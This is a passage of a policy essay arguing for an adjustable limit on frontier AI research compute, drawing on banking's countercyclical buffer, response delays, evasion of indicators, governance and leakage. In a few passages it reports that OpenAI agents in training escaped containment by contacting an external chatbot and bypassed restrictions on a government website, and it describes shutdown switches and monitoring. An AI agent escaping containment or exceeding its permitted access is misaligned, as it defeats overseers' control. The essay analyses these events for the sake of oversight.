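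Dual reporting is cheaper and probably worth starting first. Mehta proposes that companies publish both their own figure and the standard one, with outside audits and penalties for serious misreporting. If a company's own figure dropped from 80% of the standard one to 50% in a year, an auditor would know to check its classifications. The difference wouldn't prove cheating, since the company may have good reasons for classifying as it does. A few years of such reports would also help a regulator decide where to set a floor.

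Companies gain less from slightly distorting an indicator if the limit tightens gradually. Suppose research compute may grow by 50% a year if a capability index rises by less than 20 points that year, but only by 20% if it rises by 20 or more. Lowering a reading of 20.1 by 0.2 points would let a company grow its compute by 50% instead of 20%. If the limit instead fell steadily from 50% to 20% as the index's annual rise went from 15 to 25 points, the same change would gain the company only 0.6 percentage points. Mehta also warns that if controls tighten suddenly at a milestone, companies may race to reach it first or conceal their progress.

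But a slope has to be wide compared with the measurement error, and the Basel buffer's slope is too narrow. Its guide rises from zero to 2.5% over 8 points of the credit gap. Edge and Meisenzahl found that an error of 4.7 points is typical, and an error that size can move the guide by about 1.5 percentage points, more than half its range.

Mehta would still tighten the limit immediately when a model crosses a preset danger threshold. This exception is reasonable, but the test could give a false positive, so the authority should repeat it while the tighter limit is in force.

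These remedies would not reveal a danger that no indicator measures. A baseline limit, like banking's positive neutral rate, would still apply in that case, and it would be hard to game because it would not depend on the indicators. But it would also slow development in every quarter, including the safe ones.

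## How fast must the throttle respond?

Even an accurate indicator describes the past. While an authority measures, publishes, decides, gives notice and enforces, companies keep improving the models that prompted it to act.

### Adding up the delay

For the bank buffer, the delay begins in a quarter when credit is growing too fast. Officials have to wait for the quarter to end, and statistical agencies then typically take about three months to publish the credit and GDP figures. If the committee reviews the buffer quarterly, its next meeting could be up to three months after that. Banks then get up to a year's notice of an increase. Some start raising capital as soon as they hear about it, which shortens the delay, but they don't have to start early.

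An AI authority could act much faster. METR needs a week or two to measure a model's time horizon, and companies could report their compute use every two weeks and switch chips from research to serving customers within days. The AI column below shows a plausible fast regime based on these figures.

| Stage | Bank buffer | Fast AI throttle |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring | Up to 3 months | 2 weeks |
| Publishing | About 3 months | 1 week |
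| Deciding | Up to 3 months | 2 weeks |
| Giving notice | Up to 12 months | 1 week |
| Taking effect | At once | A few days |
| Total, with full notice | 15 to 21 months | About 6.5 weeks, or 1.5 months |

Two weeks for a decision is the most optimistic figure. American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments, which takes months, so Congress would have to let the authority change the setting by order. The total also assumes that testers see models that are still internal. If they saw only released models, every month a company used a model privately before release would add a month to the delay.

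Cutting the notice period saves the most time, and AI developers need less notice than banks do. A bank has to earn or raise the extra capital, while a developer only has to move chips it already owns. Long notice would also give developers time to rush through the experiments that the limit would restrict.

### How far models improve in the meantime

Suppose a capability measure has just reached the level at which officials would want a tighter limit. If it doubles every D months and the total delay is L months, then by the time the limit takes effect it will have grown by a factor of:

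overshoot = 2^(L/D)

The two doubling times reported for METR's time horizon, seven months and four, give the following overshoots:

| Total delay | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 15 months | 4.4 | 13 |
| 1.5 months | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The true rate may lie between the two. Epoch AI finds that growth in the time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months. A 15-month delay would then allow an eightfold overshoot.

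Bank regulators can tolerate long delays because credit grows slowly. Spain's private debt took nine years to double as a share of GDP during its boom, so the ratio grew by only about 10% over 15 months.

The formula assumes a steady doubling time, so it understates the overshoot when progress is accelerating, which is when an authority would most want to act. If the doubling time fell from seven months to four halfway through a 15-month delay, the overshoot would be 7.7 instead of 4.4.

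A fourfold overshoot doesn't necessarily make a model four times as dangerous. When a model's time horizon doubles from 10 hours to 20, it can complete software tasks twice as long with the same success rate. That may make no difference to safety, or it may make the model capable of a serious cyberattack for the first time. The harm also depends on how many copies are running, what they can access and how well people have secured their systems. Other capability measures don't grow by doubling. The best score on Epoch's index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so it would rise 17 or 18 points during a 15-month delay, roughly the gap between the Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024 and GPT-5.2 of December 2025. During a delay of six and a half weeks, it would rise less than 2 points, which is within the index's margin of error.

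An authority can compensate for a delay by acting earlier, but the longer the delay, the weaker the evidence it has to act on. Suppose officials want a tighter limit in force by the time models can do 40-hour tasks, and the time horizon doubles every four months. With a delay of 1.5 months, they would have to start when the horizon reached 31 hours. With a delay of 15 months, they would have to start at 3 hours, when the models would look harmless and few people would accept the need for a limit.

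### How quickly OpenAI stopped

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are the best evidence of how quickly a developer can act. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack in July, the company stopped running its frontier models on research jobs that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It then decided job by job what could safely resume. By 18 August it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many jobs involving Astra, its next major model, were waiting to move to more secure systems.

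OpenAI had by then set response-time targets for emergencies. Its monitoring system was to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert was among the most serious, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

In the next emergency, on 20 September, an agent in training managed to send a question to an external chatbot. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand (TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026)). OpenAI then paused training until 1 October and, during the pause, added blocks at two independent layers of its network. It abandoned the run and planned a new one. On 23 October,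 it announced that training had resumed (Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)).

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central switch the company has since built for research jobs. The switch halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job, and output also stops if the switch fails. It is one of the safeguards in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, attributes the remaining 35-second delay to computers storing each job's permission to run for a short time before checking it again. The company is trying to reduce the delay to zero. Because the switch acts on the system that runs the models, it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function.

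So a company can stop almost as soon as it is ordered to, but the authorities can take far longer to learn that they should give the order. OpenAI began treating the Hugging Face attack as a security incident on 5 July and disclosed it on 21 July. In June, one of its agents bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website for health statistics, and TechSpot reports that the authorities heard about it only in September. Even the 15 days that California's SB 53 allows for reporting would use up a third of the fast regime's total delay. An authority that wanted to respond sooner would gain more from a 24-hour reporting rule than from faster compliance with its orders.

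These pauses were also easier than changing an industry-wide limit would be. OpenAI knew the details, made its own decision and stopped only part of its work. Axios observed in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping altogether. An outside order would apply to companies that had had no incident, and they might contest it. Moving a third of a company's chips to customer use would take longer than halting a job.

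### Slow averages, fast triggers and standing limits

Officials can reduce errors by averaging several readings, but this adds to the delay. When a measure is rising steadily, its average over the past three months matches its value six weeks ago. Using that average would double the fast regime's delay to three months. If capabilities double every four months, the overshoot would rise from 1.3 to 1.7, or to 3.7 with a 12-month average.

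Mehta therefore uses averages of past readings only for the normal setting, and has the controls tighten at once when a preset danger threshold is crossed. Averaging suits noisy benchmark scores, but it would only obscure a finding that a model had broken out of a secure test environment.

Mehta also warns that AI surges last weeks to quarters, which leaves little time for the kind of judgement that bank regulators exercise. Officials could do much of their deliberating in advance and publish how far each type of finding would normally move the limit. When a finding came in, they would only have to confirm that the evidence was sound and that no exception applied. Officials would not foresee every finding, so the authority would also need a general power to tighten the limit for a short period in response to those they had missed.

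A standing limit avoids the delay because it is already in force when trouble starts. The positive neutral rate does this for banks, and Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would do the same for AI. A minimum age for research models also becomes stricter when progress speeds up, even if no official notices the change. If time horizons doubled every four months instead of seven, the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule would restrict research to models whose longest tasks were 79% shorter than those of the newest models, up from 59%.

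However, the nine-month rule responds only to the speed of progress. It would not tighten if progress stayed steady but models became better at deceiving their overseers, so it would still need triggers alongside it.

### Tightening quickly and loosening slowly

The main argument for tightening quickly and loosening slowly is that an authority that tightens too late can't undo the training of a dangerous model, whereas companies can still build the delayed models if it loosens too late. The argument isn't conclusive, because delay can also cause irreversible losses, such as the death of a patient waiting for a new drug. It is strongest for dangers that could affect everyone at once.

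A rule that tightens faster than it loosens can also become steadily stricter by accident. In an invented example, each alarm cuts a research cap by 5 percentage points, and each quarter without an alarm raises it by 1 point. If false alarms occur in 20% of quarters, they lower the cap by an average of 1 point a quarter, while the quiet quarters raise it by an average of 0.8. The cap would fall by 8 points over ten years even if AI never became more dangerous, and opponents of pacing could fairly call that a gradual ban.

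Raising the cap faster in quiet quarters would stop the drift, but it would also loosen the limit after genuine alarms. A better rule would let an emergency cut expire after, say, 60 days unless a repeat test confirms the finding. Cuts caused by false alarms would then be brief, and the slow procedure would apply only to confirmed dangers.

Measurement error causes a different problem near a trigger. Suppose officials tighten whenever an index is rising by more than 20 points a year and loosen whenever it is rising by less. If the true pace is exactly 20, random errors will put about half the readings above it and half below, and the setting will change about every second quarter. This would be very costly for companies that plan training runs and customer contracts months ahead.

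Engineers solve this with a dead band, a range of readings that triggers no change. A thermostat might turn the heating on at 19°C and off at 21°C, and leave it alone in between. The authority could tighten when the index was rising by more than 23 points a year, consider loosening only when it was rising by less than 17, and otherwise do nothing. The band has to be wider than the usual measurement error, or the flickering will continue.

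A dead band delays the response. If a time horizon doubles every four months and officials wait until it is 20% above the level that worries them, they lose about another month. They can avoid most of this delay by applying the band only to gradual indicators, so that a serious incident still triggers an immediate response.

Beyond the edges of the band, the setting should still change gradually, so that companies gain little by shading a result.

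### The jump when the limit loosens

While a limit is in force, companies keep buying chips and researchers keep having ideas. When it loosens, they can use all the chips and ideas they have accumulated. Carlsmith worries about this build-up, which he calls an overhang. The AI Futures Project expects some build-up even during a complete halt with all compute used to serve customers, because companies could stockpile training data and their engineers would keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models.

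The size of the jump depends on how much of the lost progress a company can quickly recover. If a limit has put it S months behind, and it recovers a share c of that, its capability measure jumps by:

jump = 2^(c × S / D)

A year at half speed leaves a company six months behind. If capabilities double every four months, measured capability jumps 2.8-fold if the company makes up all the lost progress and 1.7-fold if it makes up half. If it makes up none, there is no jump, and the company continues from its current level.

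Nobody has measured c. It would be low if progress depends mainly on experiments, because researchers who couldn't run them wouldn't know which of their ideas worked. New training runs also take months, so even a large stock of good ideas would take time to produce a better model. But a company whose total compute doubles every year would have twice as much compute at the end of a one-year limit, and could use it to test its backlog quickly. If gw is right that OpenAI's recent improvement in pretraining loss came from a two-year backlog of research, it would be an example of very fast recovery. It would not be evidence about c if it came from AI speeding up the research.

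How much progress a limit stores up also depends on its type. A cap on the size of single training runs probably stores up the most, because researchers can keep testing ideas in small experiments and then combine them in one large run when the cap rises. A cap on all research compute leaves them with fewer tested ideas. An age rule stores up finished models, which researchers can use as soon as the wait gets shorter.

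Supporters of pacing can reply that even a complete catch-up would leave models no more capable than they would have been without the limit, and that safety researchers would have had extra time. This is a good answer if the researchers used that time well. But the jump itself would still be dangerous, since six months' worth of new capabilities could arrive in a few weeks, before anyone had tested the safeguards on them.

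Loosening gradually spreads the catch-up out. If a company recovers six months of progress over three months, it advances at three times its normal pace. If it takes a year, it advances at one and a half times its normal pace. The authority would have to allow for this when reading its indicators. Otherwise it might mistake the catch-up for a new surge and tighten again, which would hold back more progress and set off a cycle. It could publish the catch-up it expects before each step, and wait at least as long as the delay before taking the next, so that it can see what the last step did. With a delay of 1.5 months, quarterly steps would be slow enough. With a 15-month delay, the authority would have to wait more than a year between steps.

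OpenAI restarted its own work in roughly this way. In August it gave safety and alignment jobs priority in the move to secure systems, and used smaller training runs to check its safeguards before starting the largest one. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI treats that as an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. An authority that refused to loosen its limits without a complete safety case might therefore wait for years while the stock of unused progress kept growing. Loosening in small steps, with evidence about only the next increment, would require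 less proof and release less progress at a time.

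## Who sets the limit, and what keeps it from being loosened in a boom?

An adjustable limit is of little use if officials leave it loose while AI is advancing fastest. But that is when tightening it would cost companies the most. Bank regulators face the same problem in a credit boom, and economists call the regulators' tendency to put off tightening "inaction bias". *Inaction in Macroprudential Supervision* (Schammo, 2019) describes the usual explanation, that a tighter rule has visible costs now and uncertain benefits later. If an AI authority cut research compute by a fifth, companies could list the cancelled projects within days, but nobody could point to the disaster that the cut had prevented.

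Waiting can be sensible if better data are on the way. Schammo notes that the risk of irreversible losses can be an argument for either waiting or acting. Outsiders will find it hard to tell why an official is waiting, because one who has given in to lobbying and one who wants another quarter's data will both say that it is too soon to act.

### Elections and committees

In *Electoral cycles in macroprudential regulation*, Müller (2019) looked for political pressure around 221 elections in 58 countries between 2000 and 2014. The study concentrated on capital requirements for particular kinds of lending, mostly mortgages and consumer credit. Regulators were less likely to tighten these in the quarter before an election. The effect was more than twice as large in a credit boom, and about ten times as large before close elections as before predictable ones. Müller found no clear sign that regulators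 caught up afterwards.

Müller found no evidence that bank lobbying explained the pattern, and thinks politicians were trying not to upset voters. Making the central bank independent helped little, although it does seem to keep elections from influencing interest rates. One possible reason is that neglect is harder to show when officials have a vague goal. Financial stability is a much vaguer goal than low inflation, and AI safety is vaguer than either.

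The evidence is thin, however. Müller's data include only 51 changes to these requirements, and about three would have fallen in the quarter before an election if they had been spread evenly over time. Gáspár, Sandström and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis in a paper also titled *Electoral Cycles in Macroprudential Regulation*. The results held up under different statistical methods but disappeared with newer data. Electoral pressure is worth guarding against, but this evidence can't show how strong it is.

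The type of institution may matter more. Edge and Liang (2020), in *Financial Stability Governance and Basel III Macroprudential Capital Buffers*, studied the committees that many governments set up after 2008 to bring together the central bank, bank regulators and the finance ministry. Of the 58 countries in their sample, 12 had such a committee before the crisis and 47 had one by 2017. Only 13 of the committees were strong, which generally meant they had a legal basis, a chair, a voting procedure and some power to act. That power could be a tool of their own, or the right to tell another agency either to act or to explain publicly why it would not.

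Countries with the strongest committees were three times as likely to use the countercyclical buffer as those with the weakest. Countries with small committees were also more likely to use it than those with large ones. Most committees had four or more agencies, and countries with committees of that size were less likely to use the buffer than countries that gave the job to a single agency.

The probability of using the buffer was about 45% to 50% where a committee or the finance ministry set it, or where a committee had a formal advisory role. The probability was only a third as high where the existing bank regulator was in charge. This is surprising, since finance ministers answer to voters and regulators usually don't. Edge and Liang suggest that bank regulators are used to judging one bank at a time, whereas a body with a new job has to develop a way of assessing the whole system.

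Only 14 countries had used the buffer by May 2019, so one or two unusual cases could affect these results. Governments hit hard in 2008 might also have been keener both to create strong committees and to raise buffers. Edge and Liang allowed for the size of each country's banking losses and still found a difference. They did not examine whether raising the buffer was the right decision.

For AI, this is a reason not to let whichever agency already tests models set the limit, unless a separate committee has to vote on the pace of the whole industry.

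### The buffer that America never raised

The US Federal Reserve adopted its framework for the countercyclical buffer in 2016 and has never set the buffer above zero. The framework allows an increase when risks to the financial system are "meaningfully above normal". bankregblog's *Activating the CCyB* counts three public votes to keep the rate at zero, in December 2017, March 2019 and December 2020. The Fed had said it expected to consider the rate at least once a year, but it announced no decision in 2021 or in the first part of 2022. The Fed's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) gives each bank's total as the sum of a minimum, a buffer based on stress tests and, for the largest banks, a surcharge, with no countercyclical part.

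Randal Quarles, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, explained why the Fed had kept the buffer at zero in a speech, *Frameworks for the Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (Quarles, 2019). American banks already faced high permanent requirements. Companies had borrowed heavily, but household debt had fallen and banks relied much less on short-term funding than before 2008, so overall risk looked normal. Quarles conceded that this approach would often leave the Fed with no buffer to cut if conditions suddenly got worse, and it had none when the pandemic began a year later.

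In March 2019, Fed governor Lael Brainard cast the only vote against keeping the countercyclical capital buffer at zero, according to American Banker's *Fed votes against deploying big-bank capital buffer*. She argued that markets don't push banks to build reserves in good times, so independent regulators should "serve as a counterweight". In 2022, Minneapolis Fed president Neel Kashkari was still calling for an increase.

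A columnist in American Banker blames the design of the buffer. Raising it would signal to investors that the Fed saw unusual danger, which could itself set off a sell-off, so there is never a good time to do it. A positive neutral rate avoids much of this problem, because a buffer that is in force every year does not suggest that anything is wrong. Similarly, if an authority imposed its first limit on AI only when it was frightened, the announcement could shake a stock market in which AI plays a very large part. If a moderate limit were already in force, a small change would be less dramatic.

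Kress and Zhang (2024) argue in *The Macroprudential Myth* that most regulation introduced since 2008 consists of "supersized versions" of older tools for checking one bank at a time. Stress tests, for example, estimate each bank's losses but largely ignore how one bank's troubles spread to others. An AI authority could similarly end up focusing on individual developers, because reviewing each one's safety documents is familiar work that produces a clear result. Deciding that the entire industry is moving too fast would antagonise every developer at once.

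American rules also change with elections, even when the underlying law stays the same. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a panel of regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary, can place a large non-bank firm under the Fed's supervision if its failure could endanger the financial system. In 2019, under President Trump, the council said it would first weigh the costs and benefits and consider how likely the firm was to get into financial trouble. In 2023, under President Biden, it dropped those conditions. In 2026, under Trump again, it proposed making it harder to place firms under Fed supervision.

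### Rules against discretion

A binding formula would give officials less room to delay. Schammo cites the economist Claudio Borio, who helped develop the credit gap and argues that rules help regulators withstand "overwhelming political economy pressures". But Borio accepts that firms find it harder to evade measures they can't predict, so he would leave officials limited discretion while relying on simple rules as far as possible.

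*From Official Guidelines to Practice* (Döme and Sigmund, 2025) estimates that if European authorities had strictly followed the Basel formula before 2008, banks would have had about €289 billion of extra capital in 2006. Governments later spent about €240 billion supporting financial institutions. Comparing the two figures overstates what the formula would have achieved, because capital in one country's banks can't cover losses in another's. For example, the formula would have required no extra capital for lending within Germany, where the credit gap was far below zero.

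Döme and Sigmund find that European authorities have followed neither the Basel formula nor the additional indicators recommended by the ESRB since 2014. The main influence on the authorities' decisions was whether they had adopted a positive neutral rate. How a country funded its banking supervision also influenced them. An official cited in Eurofi's *Macroprudential framework review* (2026) said that differences in risk did not fully explain why countries raised their buffers at different times and by different amounts.

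In the presentation *Macroprudential policy too complex too late too weak*, the economist Isabel Schnabel says that guided discretion "has worked poorly" because the credit gap is unreliable and its prominence delayed action.

Governments can loosen strict rules during a boom too, as Spain did with its provisioning formula. A rule only shifts political pressure from each quarterly decision to the rule itself. That still helps, because rewriting a rule usually takes longer and attracts more attention than quietly leaving a setting unchanged.

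An AI authority has no formula good enough to follow automatically, so a proposal by the economist Charles Goodhart, which Schammo describes, would suit it better. The authority would choose "presumptive indicators" in advance. If one crossed its trigger level, the authority would have to act or explain publicly why no action was needed. This would force officials to make a decision, though it could still be a bad one. For instance, they might have 14 days to reply and have to say what evidence would change their minds.

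The bank buffer shows that published reasons are a weak defence on their own. They would work better if each committee member had to sign an opinion, and if the authority later compared its past explanations with what had happened. Brainard's dissent did not change the Fed's decision, but it left a record that critics could use.

### Making it harder to loosen than to leave alone

Officials tend to leave things as they are, so the default setting matters a great deal. Congress could write a moderate limit into law and require a committee vote to loosen it. The limit would then stay in force if the committee couldn't decide.

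A higher voting threshold would strengthen this protection. Suppose a committee has seven members and, during a boom, each has a 60% chance of voting to loosen the limit. If they vote independently, a simple majority will loosen it 71% of the time. If loosening takes five votes, the figure falls to 42%. When the evidence is strong enough to give each member a 90% chance of voting to loosen, the committee will still reach five votes 97% of the time. Real members would read the same news and face the same lobbyists, so their votes would be less independent and the protection weaker.

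*Rethinking Countercyclical Financial Regulation* also recommends automatic rules, and the Cleveland Fed's *Are the New Basel III Capital Buffers Countercyclical?* (2018) suggests a bank buffer that falls by formula in a recession. For AI, automatic tightening would be more useful than automatic loosening, because loosening should depend on readiness.

Expiry dates can help in the same way. In 2020 the Fed temporarily let large banks leave government bonds and central bank deposits out of one of their capital calculations. Banks lobbied to keep the relief, but the Fed let it expire as scheduled on 31 March 2021. An AI authority could make every loosening temporary, so that companies would have to argue for it again after six or twelve months. This would delay political pressure without removing it. In November 2025, American regulators permanently relaxed a related requirement for the largest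 banks.

A sunset clause for the whole law might win votes from sceptics, who reasonably fear that emergency powers will outlast the emergency. But if the law were due to expire in a boom, the limit would end unless Congress renewed it, so opponents would only have to block the renewal. Congress could instead require itself to review the law and vote on it every few years, with the law staying in force if Congress failed to do so.

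### The case against insulating the regulator

Each of these defences takes some power away from elected politicians, and the choices involve value judgments as well as technical ones. An engineer can estimate how often an alarm will be wrong, but has no special authority to decide how to weigh a patient's wait for a new drug against a small risk of catastrophe.

Central banks have a stronger claim to independence on interest rates, because legislators can give them an inflation target and check the result. Goodhart points out that financial stability has no generally accepted measure. AI safety has none either, so voters would struggle to tell a prudent committee from a timid or incompetent one.

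The regulator might also abuse its power. It would see companies' most valuable secrets, and its decisions would be worth billions to some companies. It could relax the limit for a company with allies in the White House or tighten it for one that had criticised the president. Legal independence may not prevent this. In 2025 President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed him to remove them only for cause. Officials who are insulated from voters might still favour the industry, since they may hope to work there later.

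Excessive caution is another danger. Officials would face public blame for failing to prevent a catastrophe, but little for a cure that arrived three years late. Schammo notes that inaction can also mean failing to loosen a rule in time. A strict default combined with a high voting threshold would make that mistake more likely.

A reasonable compromise would be for Congress to set the default limit and the range around it, and for a small committee to adjust the limit within that range. Every company would face the same published rule, which would leave less room for favouritism than licensing each model separately. The committee would have to justify keeping the limit tight as well as loosening it, companies could appeal to the courts, and Congress could overrule the committee with an ordinary law. This would give up some protection against loosening in a boom. The committee could not stop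 the public and its representatives if they were determined to speed up, but it could delay them and make them do it openly.

### The pressures of 2026

AI companies and their investors have a lot to lose from a limit. Karpf notes that Anthropic was promoting a potential market of $30 trillion as it prepared to sell shares. Its compute commitments are so large that it needs its revenue to keep growing. Now that anyone can buy its shares, a decision to tighten the limit could also cost ordinary savers money the same day.

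Competition with China gives officials a more respectable reason to loosen the limit. A report that a Chinese laboratory has caught up may be hard to check, and few politicians would want to ignore it. Amodei wants to keep export controls on China while seeking an agreement on safety, and he welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help in an emergency, but it doesn't commit either country to a slower pace.

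Some opponents see pacing as a way for the leading companies to protect themselves. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic for Amodei's November proposals. David Sacks, the Trump adviser, called them "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Critics can also point to the leaked text of a bill that Anthropic backs. The charge is strongest against limits based on a company's past size, which would keep the largest companies ahead. It is weaker against an equal cap on every company's research compute, because that would restrict the largest companies first.

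President Trump's position changed several times in about nine weeks. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. On 4 October he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. Companies would have found it very hard to plan around a limit that depended on the president's current view.

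Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) says that strong AI legislation has become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. It also reports that campaign groups favouring AI safety did well and the industry's groups did poorly. In banking, politicians hesitate to restrict mortgages during a credit boom because voters want them, but many American voters seem to want more control over AI. For now, an elected Congress might be more willing than an independent committee to tighten the limit. That could change if voters came to depend on AI for their incomes or medical care.

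Companies also face legal risks if they try to slow down together. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. American law generally allows competitors to lobby together for regulation, but a private agreement to restrict output is much riskier. A limit set by a public authority would avoid most of this problem.

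### Can companies pace themselves?

Anthropic's record shows how hard it is for one company to keep such a promise. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company committed to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it replaced that commitment with a more flexible policy that relies on published safety goals and regular risk reports. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

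Anthropic gave several reasons for giving up the promise. If it stopped while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and some of the strongest safeguards were beyond what one company could achieve without government help. Governments had also been slower to act than it had hoped. These are serious arguments, but they would apply to almost any voluntary limit once it began to hurt the company that set it, and Anthropic gave up the promise as it was becoming more likely to matter.

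Amodei still believes that a company can influence its rivals by example. He says Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. This may well work for testing or publishing research, but it is less likely to work for a slowdown, because a rival gains ground by not slowing down.

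Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine but objects to letting the industry design its own regulation. He argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. Public enforcement would address the complaint about revisions. The complaint about who benefits is harder to avoid, because a good rule may still benefit the company that suggested it.

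### Evaluators inside the companies

The dispute is sharpest over embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting them. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. By November Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had called for similar steps across the industry.

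Karpf replies that supervisors are inside banks only because the government requires it and can impose large fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator earning a fifth of that would eventually apply for one. If the company or its backers paid a competitive salary, the evaluator would depend on them. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

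Bank supervisors have sometimes grown too close to the banks despite their legal authority. After the 2008 crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision. His 2009 report found that staff deferred too much to banks and were afraid to speak up. Carmen Segarra, an examiner the New York Fed placed at Goldman Sachs in 2011, secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. On the recordings, colleagues raised only mild questions about a deal that one of them had privately called "legal but shady". The New York Fed dismissed her after seven months and disputed her account.

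On-site supervision still seems to be better than none. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compared similar American banks that received different amounts of attention from supervisors. The more closely supervised banks made less risky loans and had steadier results, without growing more slowly. Rules can also reduce examiners' temptation to please a future employer. American law makes senior bank examiners wait a year before taking a job at a bank they have overseen.

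An AI authority could pay evaluators from a levy on all developers, move them between companies every two or three years and impose a similar waiting period. It would have to pay them well, because a year without an industry salary is a much larger sacrifice in AI than in banking. Frequent moves would also leave evaluators with less expertise, since it takes time to learn how a company trains its models.

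Evaluators also need someone who will act on what they find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them. An evaluator who finds a serious fault at an AI company should be able to report it directly to the authority. The authority would then have a fixed number of days to tighten the limit or publish its reasons for leaving it unchanged.

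## What if development moves outside the limit?

A limit slows only the developers it covers, and the others may speed up in response. Goodhart (2008), in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation*, explains that this is hard to avoid because any rule strict enough to matter puts the firms it covers at a disadvantage to those just outside it, so business moves across the boundary. Economists call this leakage. One example was the "bill leak" that undermined Britain's corset. Nobody could say exactly how much credit escaped in that case, but there is an estimate for a later British one.

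### How much bank lending leaked

Between 1998 and 2007 Britain's Financial Services Authority gave each bank it regulated its own minimum capital ratio, from 8% up to 23%. The requirements covered 104 banks, both British banks and British subsidiaries of foreign banks, but not the 173 British branches of foreign banks. A branch is legally part of its parent, so the parent's home regulator supervised it and typically required 8%.

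In *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (2014), Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek used this difference to measure leakage. They first had to rule out that the regulator was reacting to bad loans, which would have reduced a bank's lending anyway. The regulator's reviews concentrated on management and reporting systems, and changes in a bank's capital requirement were unrelated to changes in its loan losses. For each foreign branch, the researchers then identified the regulated banks that lent to the same industries and isolated the part of those banks' lending explained by changes in capital requirements.

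When tighter requirements cut the regulated banks' lending growth by 1 percentage point, the competing branches' growth rose by about 3 points. The branches were much smaller, lending £630 million on average against £9.5 billion for a regulated bank, but there were more of them. The share of the cut that they offset was therefore:

3 × (0.63 / 9.5) × (173 / 104) ≈ 0.33

Leakage offset about a third of the reduction. The researchers consider this a lower bound, because companies could also borrow directly from abroad or sell bonds. By this estimate, the policy still kept most of its effect.

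By the same calculation, leakage in other industries depends on how strongly firms outside the limit respond and how large they are compared with the firms inside it.

### How reciprocity works

Bank regulators dealt with the foreign branches through reciprocity. Suppose a bank based in country A does a fifth of its private lending in country B, where the countercyclical buffer is 2%, and the rest at home, where it is zero. The Basel Committee's *Buffers above the regulatory minimum* sets out what happens:

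1. Country B announces its rate and reports it to the Bank for International Settlements, which publishes it.
2. The bank sorts its loans by where the final risk lies. If a company in country C has guaranteed a loan to a borrower in B, the loan counts as C's.
3. The bank averages the national rates, weighting each by that country's share of its capital charge for private credit. If all its loans are equally risky, the result is 0.4%, which it applies to all its risk-weighted assets.
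4. Country A's regulator makes sure the bank complies. It may demand more than B's rate for the loans in B, but not less.

Reciprocity is mandatory between members of the Basel Committee for buffer rates up to 2.5%. It is voluntary for higher rates, for buffers set by non-members, and for buffers on one type of loan, such as Switzerland's mortgage buffer. No country gives up power over its own banks, as the Basel Committee's guidelines point out, and each gets protection from foreign competitors.

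According to the BIS, the system works because the countries already share definitions of capital and risk-weighted assets, and because banks must publish where their loans are. Running such a system is much harder without this data. In *Voluntary reciprocity of macroprudential measures*, Baptista, Herbert and colleagues (2026) reviewed ten years of a European scheme in which countries choose whether to copy each other's measures. National authorities mentioned missing data more often than any other problem, even though European banks fill in common reporting forms. Compliance with the scheme has been high, but an authority can comply by explaining why it won't copy a measure.

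### Ways around an AI limit

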